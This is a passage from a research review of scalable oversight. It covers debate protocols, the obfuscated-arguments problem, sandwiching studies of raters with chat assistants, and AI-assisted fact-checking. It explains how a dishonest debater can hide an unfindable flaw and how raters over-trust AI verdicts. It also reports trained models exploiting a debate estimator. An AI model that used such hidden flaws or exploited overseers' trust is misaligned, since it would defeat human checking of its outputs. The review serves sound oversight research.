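Raters would have to pass about 99.5% of sound steps to accept nine in ten sound twenty-step arguments. Simpler steps might make that possible, but the experiment did not test whether they would.

The experiment also did not compare judging steps separately with judging the whole argument. No group of raters saw an entire argument with subclaims, and none read the review, which would have taken only a few minutes. The claims also favoured the method, because the writers knew the experiment's purpose and were told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. Even with these claims, separate judgements distinguished true claims from false ones only moderately well.

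### Flaws that neither side can find

A better critic could have explained most of the flaws that Ought's raters missed. In the same year, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described flaws that no critic could find. They had tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and raters. The debaters broke their arguments into claims and pursued one disputed claim at a time until they reached something a rater could judge. But a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

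They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. The debater picks another statement, A, which has an even chance of being true and which neither side can settle, and then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, while the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. So exactly one of the two is false, and the honest debater can't tell which. The dishonest debater can split each assertion in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, only one of which is false.

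A similar trick works with large numbers. A quick test can show that a number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, by asserting that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can't tell which half to attack without knowing where a factor lies, and for a large enough number neither debater can work that out.

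Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is bad. A rater who checks 10 steps at random has a 10% chance of checking the bad one, and would need to check 50 for an even chance. These figures assume that the rater always recognises the bad step. If the rater recognises it only half the time, checking 10 steps finds the bad step 5% of the time. If 20 of the 100 steps were bad, 10 random checks would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

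The honest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long, sound argument. In both cases, nearly every step a rater checks will be correct. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about the physics problems also became long, and that a single error could undermine them. To side with the honest debater on a particular step, raters often needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers considered probably unreasonable.

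A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was deceptive in this way. The reply was that an expert may recognise such an argument only by a feel for physics problems, which is hard to justify to a rater. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and it published examples rather than error rates. The problem is well established in logic, but this work does not measure how often it would mislead raters in practice.

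Barnes and Christiano concluded that raters could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn its conclusion. Much of the later theory makes this condition precise.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed that both debaters write down their complete arguments before the debate begins. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops a protocol of this kind and proves what it can achieve.

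In its simplest version, the first debater writes out every step in a form that people could check. The second debater reads everything and points to a step that looks wrong, and a rater judges only that step. In the example with 100 steps, the second debater finds the bad one, so the rater doesn't have to check ten steps and hope it is among them. The trick with large numbers fails because the first debater would have to write out every division that supposedly found no factor, and could never finish.

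The main result applies to any answer that people could verify by extensively checking a written argument. When two debaters compete, the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the argument's length. The honest debater can win without doing much more work than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The proof assumes that the debaters can predict how people would judge any step. It also treats human judgement as the standard of truth, so it doesn't protect against mistakes people consistently make, but it allows for random disagreement between raters. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, the first debater leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If the second debater objects, several raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see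 a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This version requires that the final answer not change much when raters' judgements shift slightly. The number of judgements is constant, but it may be very large. If shifting every judgement by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most one point, the formula in the published protocol calls for roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Such proofs rarely minimize the number of judgements, so this figure is not an estimate of what a practical system would need. Still, the result doesn't guarantee that a handful of raters will be enough.

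*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate a judge must read when the task is exactly defined. For a computation of s simple operations, one debater writes down the result of each operation and the other points to an alleged error. The judge, who may be a person or a program, needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million operations. The general result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not address flaws that neither side can find.

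Writing out the whole argument may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may reach an answer through short reasoning that only a model can follow, while the version people could check is too long for the model to produce. The debaters would then have to explore only part of the argument, which brings back the original problem.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

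*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into a few subclaims. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Human judgement decides the last round. The prover earns a reward for showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong, either because they conflict with the final human judgement or because those in one round are inconsistent with those in the next.

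Suppose again that exactly one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still give the conclusion a 0% chance, because one step must be false. Whichever step the prover picks will almost certainly be true, so the estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point, and the prover gains almost nothing from its misleading argument.

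The proof shows that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward if it has a suitable way of splitting the problem and can answer all the resulting subclaims. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low with a comparable amount of computation. However, the bound on that computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the prover has to split a long argument into a few parts at a time.

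A suitable way of splitting must also be stable, which means that

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ε is the highest probability that any one subclaim's answer is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study gives at most a 20% chance that the conclusion changes. For an argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. An error probability of 1% per step is then enough to allow a conclusion that is certainly wrong, as in the example with one bad step.

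An honest prover whose only argument is this fragile will therefore lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from a false one. They guarantee correct answers only for most questions, and only if training leads the models to the strategies the theory describes. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier version's definition of stability.

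### What the 2026 proofs add

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to most questions. Its protocol lets the second debater either show that an argument is too fragile, in which case the first debater loses, or choose a subclaim to examine. If the argument is robust, choosing at random is enough. Suppose the first debater claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers counted as supportive must then be misreported, so checking one of them at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If the first debater claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and the second debater would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

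With several levels of subclaims, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least one in 64, and repeating the debate about 190 times gives a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people for their judgements. This supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. To do better with fragile arguments, researchers would have to make further assumptions about how people judge, or use a different kind of check.

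Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to using two debaters. Debate requires two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and they doubt that developers can count on this. They prove that a single untrusted model can be enough when a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. The model commits to its answers, and people then check a few of them. If the result can tolerate errors in 5% of the answers, the number of checks is a modest multiple of 20, however many answers there are. The paper suggests making a task robust to such errors by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though a vote would not remove errors that most of them share.

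### A first test with trained models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Guan and Hou used the reading-comprehension questions from the earlier debate experiments and trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator. Larger models replaced human judgement at the end of each debate. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

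Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory, which guarantees that good strategies exist and succeed, and ordinary training, which may not find them. The concern is reasonable, but a test on a model with about a billion parameters is weak evidence for it. Before training, their estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Training with a different form of debate went better in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind test on mathematics in which a model acted as the judge. Neither test measured how well human raters would judge the steps that such debates leave for them.

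### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of arguments in which every step matters, and AI now produces many that people don't have to check step by step. When a proof is written for Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, the computer checks every step and catches a single bad one even among 100,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring such proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate and leaving the less exact claims to raters. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) note in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions. For those results, people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. A translation that replaces "odd" with "prime" may pass every check while proving something else, and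 no algorithm can detect all such changes. But comparing one statement with its translation takes far less reading than checking the proof.

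## Answering hard questions with a chat assistant that is sometimes wrong

Debates and step-by-step arguments require an elaborate procedure, but in everyday use, a person with a hard question just asks a chat assistant and decides whether to believe the answer. Two research groups tested how well raters do this, and their results seem to conflict. Raters with an assistant did better than the assistant alone in the 2022 study but not in the 2025 study.

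### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which also supplied the stories for the debate experiments. Raters had five minutes for each story question and no time limit for the exam questions.

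Five raters worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model, then 100 different questions without it. They could ask the model anything and restart the conversation at will. Restarting helped because the model tended to repeat its earlier mistakes. After each question they saw the correct answer.

One exam question asked for the legal term for a clause restricting how buyers could divide some farmland. The rater had the model define each of the four options, restarted the conversation, and then asked the full question. For questions about the stories, raters asked for quotations and searched the text to check that they were real. Raters learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

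| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, direct answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version its reward model scored highest. Confident answers counted for more in the votes.

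According to the published summary, people using the model "substantially outperform" both the model alone and unaided people. A single rater with the model scored 18 points higher than a rater working alone on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the stories. On both tasks, the assisted rater scored about ten points higher than the model's best method. A rater with help still got nearly one question in four wrong and scored about 15 points below the experts.

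The table leaves out one rater from each task who scored well above the model without help (84% and 89%) and so did not count as a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing these raters makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. With only four raters and 100 questions per condition, chance could also shift the results by several points.

Using the assistant made raters more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

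### Did questioning the model help?

Bowman and colleagues thought that raters had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, raters sent more messages before a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than before a correct one (4.5), and were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

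This would make sense if raters answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a rater knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the others, scoring about 55. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions the rater knows and on the others. By answering 40 questions and copying the model on 60, the rater scores

40 + 0.65 × 60 = 79.

That is 14 points better than the model, even though the rater has not checked any claims. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy yields 97%, only two points better than the model. On questions outside the rater's knowledge, the strategy catches no mistakes.

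The transcripts do not prove this. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so wrong answers could be more common in long conversations even if questioning the model helps. On the stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Raters of the stories could not have known the answers in advance, but they could check the model's claims against the text.

### Raters who know the model is usually right

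Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that raters knew little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. In this first study, 192 people each answered four questions with GPT-3.5 as their assistant. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three.

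Raters were told that the assistant was usually but not always right, and were given the questioning strategies from the 2022 experiment. They spent about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. Half of them also received two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

Raters' accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have given 75%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007).

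Recchia and colleagues report that raters reached the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had got right. Compared with accepting every model answer, they therefore gained about nine correct answers per 100 questions and lost about 13.

Twenty of the 72 successes required no skill because the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it. In 40 others, raters found contradictions in its claims or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

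Raters who saw both arguments reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who did not. The arguments had no significant overall benefit in the planned tests, but in an additional analysis they improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Raters have little chance of catching an expert-sounding mistake in seven minutes without internet access. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had completed a short trial, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same subjects, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, raters estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, estimated again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They could not use other AI systems.

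GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and raters again knew only that it was usually right. Half of the raters also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
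| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% | – |

The research questions did not help. Among the first 67 raters, those who received them did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, whom the researchers offered $15 per correct answer. Experts later judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

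Each rater spent about 16 hours on research, but the results were no more accurate than accepting GPT-4's answer every time. On average, raters became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking for evidence, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several raters said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

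Part of this could be reasonable, because if an adviser is usually right and a search turns up no objection, the answer is somewhat more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on how often such a search would expose a mistake, and a non-expert researching surgery or evidence law may seldom catch one. The raters apparently gave too much weight to finding no objection.

The ten people who researched without seeing GPT-4's answers had scores that varied far more than those of the 106 raters in the main experiment. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 raters, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. People who all follow the same adviser get nearly the same score, so GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best. But the experimenters did not assign these ten people at random, and the group is too small to support a confident conclusion.

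Raters may be biased towards an answer before they see it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to judge whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. The model's general competence may already incline that person to believe the claim.

### How both results can be right

The raters in the two projects differed in how much they could add. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, the share they know is

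(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

| | 2022, exams | 2022, stories | 2025, first study | 2025, main study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Person without the model | 57% | 49% | 55% | 73% |
| Estimated share known or found | 43% | 31% | 10% | 46% |
| Model alone | 66% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% | 71% | 74% |

In the first 2025 study, raters knew little and had a better model, so they could rarely improve on its answers. That explains the main study less well, because people with internet access found many answers without the model, yet those who had both did no better. Either the model and the people searching online failed on the same questions, or seeing the model's answer kept raters from making full use of what they found.

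Raters also had different information about the model. For the story questions, Bowman and colleagues told raters that simply asking the model for the answer would get "less than three quarters right", and that the goal was 80 or 90%. They also showed raters the correct answer after every question. The 2025 raters knew that the model was usually right and received no such feedback. A rater who cannot judge between two legal arguments, but knows the model is usually right, maximises their accuracy by following the model.

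Whether assistance appears to work also depends on the baseline. In the first 2025 study, raters improved by 16 points over their own unaided answers, nearly as much as the 18 points on the exam questions in 2022. If both teams had compared raters only with and without help, both would have reported a success. The model's score also depends partly on the method used to produce its answers. The 2022 gain on exam questions was 18 points over the model's direct answers, but only ten over its best method.

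A developer also cannot infer from a model's score how well people will do when they use it. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer MMLU questions. The model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

### When people and AI do better together

A much larger body of research suggests that the 2022 result is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the effects as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

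| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people beat AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI beat people | −0.54 |

People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone. On tasks that required choosing between options, which is what most raters do, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. On tasks that involved creating content, it did better on average, but the difference was not clearly different from zero.

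Two experiments in the analysis, both using an AI system that was right 73% of the time, illustrate the difference. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. The hotel review figures are almost the same as those in Recchia and colleagues' first study. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

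The effects varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular task. Most of the experiments also predate the widespread use of chat assistants. Still, as models improve, people will probably be the weaker side on more tasks, and the combination of person and model did worst on tasks of that kind.

Feedback may change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the correct answers as they went along. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the average effect was +0.30 when people received both feedback and AI explanations, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. The positive figure is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback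 experimentally.

Bowman's raters received feedback, which might help explain their success. But their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their assisted work, so if feedback helped much, it must have helped early. A developer also cannot give feedback when nobody knows the correct answer, although raters could practise on other questions first.

### A stronger model and its least certain answers

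More recent results with a stronger model fit the same pattern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%, excluding one question set that the model had almost entirely solved. The model alone answered 80.6% of difficult QuALITY questions correctly, a higher share than single raters with an assistant had achieved in 2022.

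People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using people's answers where the model's confidence was low raised accuracy by just 0.4 points, because confidence was a poor predictor of the model's errors.

People also saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Their 0.6-point lead over the model is less than one question on a test set of 122. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the second gain was small enough to be noise.

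Xu and colleagues also tried decomposition. The model split each question into about nine parts and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with the stories but not with detecting deception. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model might produce questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively.

### Has any method beaten a single honest adviser?

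In open consultation, the adviser argues for whichever answer it considers correct. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultation. The earlier debate experiments are not such tests, because their advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

The statement still appears to hold in late 2026. Carro and colleagues again told the adviser which side to argue. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with an adviser that does not have to defend false answers, but its judges are models. The judges are also models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), in which a new method outperformed debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Xu and colleagues used human judges but did not test their methods against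 showing the model's single preferred answer. Jain and colleagues found that the form of help matters when raters check individual sentences for factual errors, but that is a narrower task.

Some evidence suggests that a better method may exist. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the 2024 experiments with model judges, debate had a similar benefit when the adviser had chosen a wrong answer, but it did not consistently improve overall accuracy.

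It is hard to demonstrate that a new method helps raters catch an adviser's mistakes when the adviser is usually right. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, and the method raises the share of mistakes that raters catch from 40% to 60% without making them worse at judging correct answers. Overall accuracy rises by only one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, an experimenter would need about 95 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group, or about 1,900 judgements per group in total. If the adviser were right 75% of the time, 380 per group would be enough. Experimenters could save money by including more wrong answers, but raters would then no longer have good reason to trust the adviser.

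## Checking AI-written sentences for factual errors

A rater who knows nothing about surgery can seldom answer a hard question about it, even after 20 minutes online. Checking a single factual sentence from a chatbot is usually easier, because somebody has published the answer and the rater only has to find it. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this task to compare several ways of helping raters. Bridgers (2024), one of the researchers, explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that factual errors are a real safety problem, that people already struggle to catch them, and that the right answer is less open to dispute than in judgements of quality.

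### Two earlier experiments with claims

Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, gave raters a short brief to read before they checked a claim. One claim was that Social Security was more or less invented at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its brief contained questions about what Social Security is, when Roosevelt introduced it and who invented it, each answered with text from the web. Raters could also use a search bar. The reference answers were verdicts from professional fact-checkers, who can spend from 15 minutes to a day on one claim.

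Paid online raters judged 500 claims. Briefs of this kind raised their accuracy by 10% over the search bar alone and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Graduate students who volunteered for a smaller test took about twice as long as the paid raters and were more accurate to begin with. With the briefs, their accuracy rose by 4% and they finished about 20% sooner.

Briefs written by people helped more than briefs written by a model. But the people who wrote the questions had first read the professional's article about the claim, so their briefs followed steps an expert had already found useful. About 45% of the paid raters who received such a brief never used the search bar, although raters were less accurate without it.

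Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared Wikipedia passages with ChatGPT explanations as aids for judging whether claims were true. The explanations also included ChatGPT's verdict on each claim. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool other raters. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
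|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both answers | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The two approximate totals are calculated from the next two columns and ChatGPT's 78% accuracy on the claims. No group was more accurate than ChatGPT alone.

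Raters who read ChatGPT's explanations took 60% less time than raters who read passages, and were equally accurate on average. But they relied too much on the explanations. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than raters with no assistance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently did not notice anything wrong.

When raters overruled a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled false a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. Raters can't rely on current models to make such obvious mistakes.

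Showing raters explanations for both answers removed the harm when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered accuracy by 14 points when it was right. Reading passages with an explanation took as long as reading passages alone and did not significantly improve accuracy.

### How the AI rater estimates its confidence

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote served as the reference answer.

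The team then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. A sentence counts as accurate only if all its claims do.

The AI rater goes through this procedure 50 times for each sentence. A program throws out the reports that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these becomes the AI's answer, and its confidence is

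reports that give the most common verdict / reports that pass the format check.

There are only two verdicts, so confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. A sentence marked accurate in 20 of 33 reports has a confidence of 0.61, and one marked accurate in 21 has a confidence of 0.64.

This measures how consistent the AI is, not how likely it is to be right. An AI that misreads the same web page the same way every time will be wrong with a confidence of 1. On these sentences, though, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well.

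### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people checked the same sentences by searching the web without AI help. Over the whole set, even their majority vote (80.6%) scored lower than the AI rater (87.7%).

But people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about one in seven.

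| AI confidence | Sentences | AI alone, correct | AI and people combined, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 | about 1,513 |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) |
| All | 1,918 | about 1,682 (87.7%) | about 1,713 (89.3%) |

The whole improvement comes from about 30 sentences. It is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the team chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which it reports the result. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so routing probably helps here, though by slightly less than 1.6 points.

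The scoring put human raters at a disadvantage because "Can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, while the AI always had to choose an answer and could be right by luck. But the scoring can also favor the raters, because the reference answers are human votes too. If trained raters and ordinary raters are misled by the same web page, the ordinary raters' mistake is marked correct. The team checked some of the reference answers and found them very accurate, but a few errors among 280 hard sentences would noticeably change the size of the gain.

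The table also shows a limit of the method. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were in sentences sent to people. Raters never saw the other 125 because the AI was confident about them, so better help for raters cannot correct those mistakes.

### Nine ways to present the same research

The AI rater's reports could also help the people who received the doubtful sentences. It was not obvious that they would, since the AI did worse than people on these sentences. In a second wave, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different selection from the AI's report.

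Two groups saw no conclusions. One received only the search results, and the other also received the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The ninth group saw two complete reports arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a single-turn debate.

The published figures allow a full comparison for three of the groups. They show how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences, before any voting.

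| Help | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed reports | 64.9% | – | – |

(The 71.3% here is unrelated to the majority vote with the same value in the first wave. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

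Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. With it, raters' accuracy rose eight points where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained even more where it was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy there by about 16 points. When the AI is wrong on four sentences in ten, those losses cancel most of the gain.

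Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without any reasoning. Seeing the verdict alone lowered their accuracy where the AI was wrong, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. All of this happened even though the instructions told raters that the assistant made mistakes, and each verdict carried a note that it could be incorrect.

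One possible reason the same research helps raters without its conclusion but misleads them with it is that the AI may find the right web page and still draw the wrong inference from it. A rater who sees only the quotation has to draw the inference unaided and will sometimes draw a better one. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was wrong, so many of the quotations behind wrong verdicts may have been good. A future test could sort sentences by the quality of the evidence instead, which would show whether raters also resist bad quotations.

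Search results alone and the two opposed reports did not help raters where the AI was right or hurt them where it was wrong. Raters may have ignored both. The opposed reports were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the team had not trained its model to argue for a given side.

The advantage of quoted evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. When nine forms of help are each compared with no help, one could easily look good by luck. The result for quoted evidence (p = 0.023) would not be significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Quoted evidence was also significantly better than only two of the other eight forms of help, the opposed reports and the verdicts with confidence.

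Support was weaker in a parallel test where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Over-reliance also persisted despite the bonus, as raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters wherever the AI was wrong.

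### Evidence and verdicts in other experiments

An independent experiment supports the distinction between evidence and verdicts more strongly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. They had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

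The false acceptance rate follows from two published figures. The share of answers that raters accepted, minus their accuracy, equals the wrong answers they accepted minus the wrong answers they rejected. With 30% of the answers wrong,

false acceptance rate = (share accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
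| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. Raters with explanations accepted more than twice as many false answers as raters with the article, but their accuracy stayed up because they hardly ever rejected a true one. This would be a bad tradeoff for training a model, though someone who looked only at accuracy and time might well choose the explanations.

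The experiment makes explanations look worse than they need to be. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, whether true or false, though it sometimes objected to a false one anyway. They told the raters that a different AI would check the answer. Raters therefore thought they were reading a check of the answer when they were usually reading a defense of it. An honest checker would presumably have misled them less often.

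Raters who saw only three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the true answers, compared with 9% for raters with the article, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. On answers that were lists or summaries, raters with the article were more accurate than the other groups, although only their lead over the explanation group was statistically clear.

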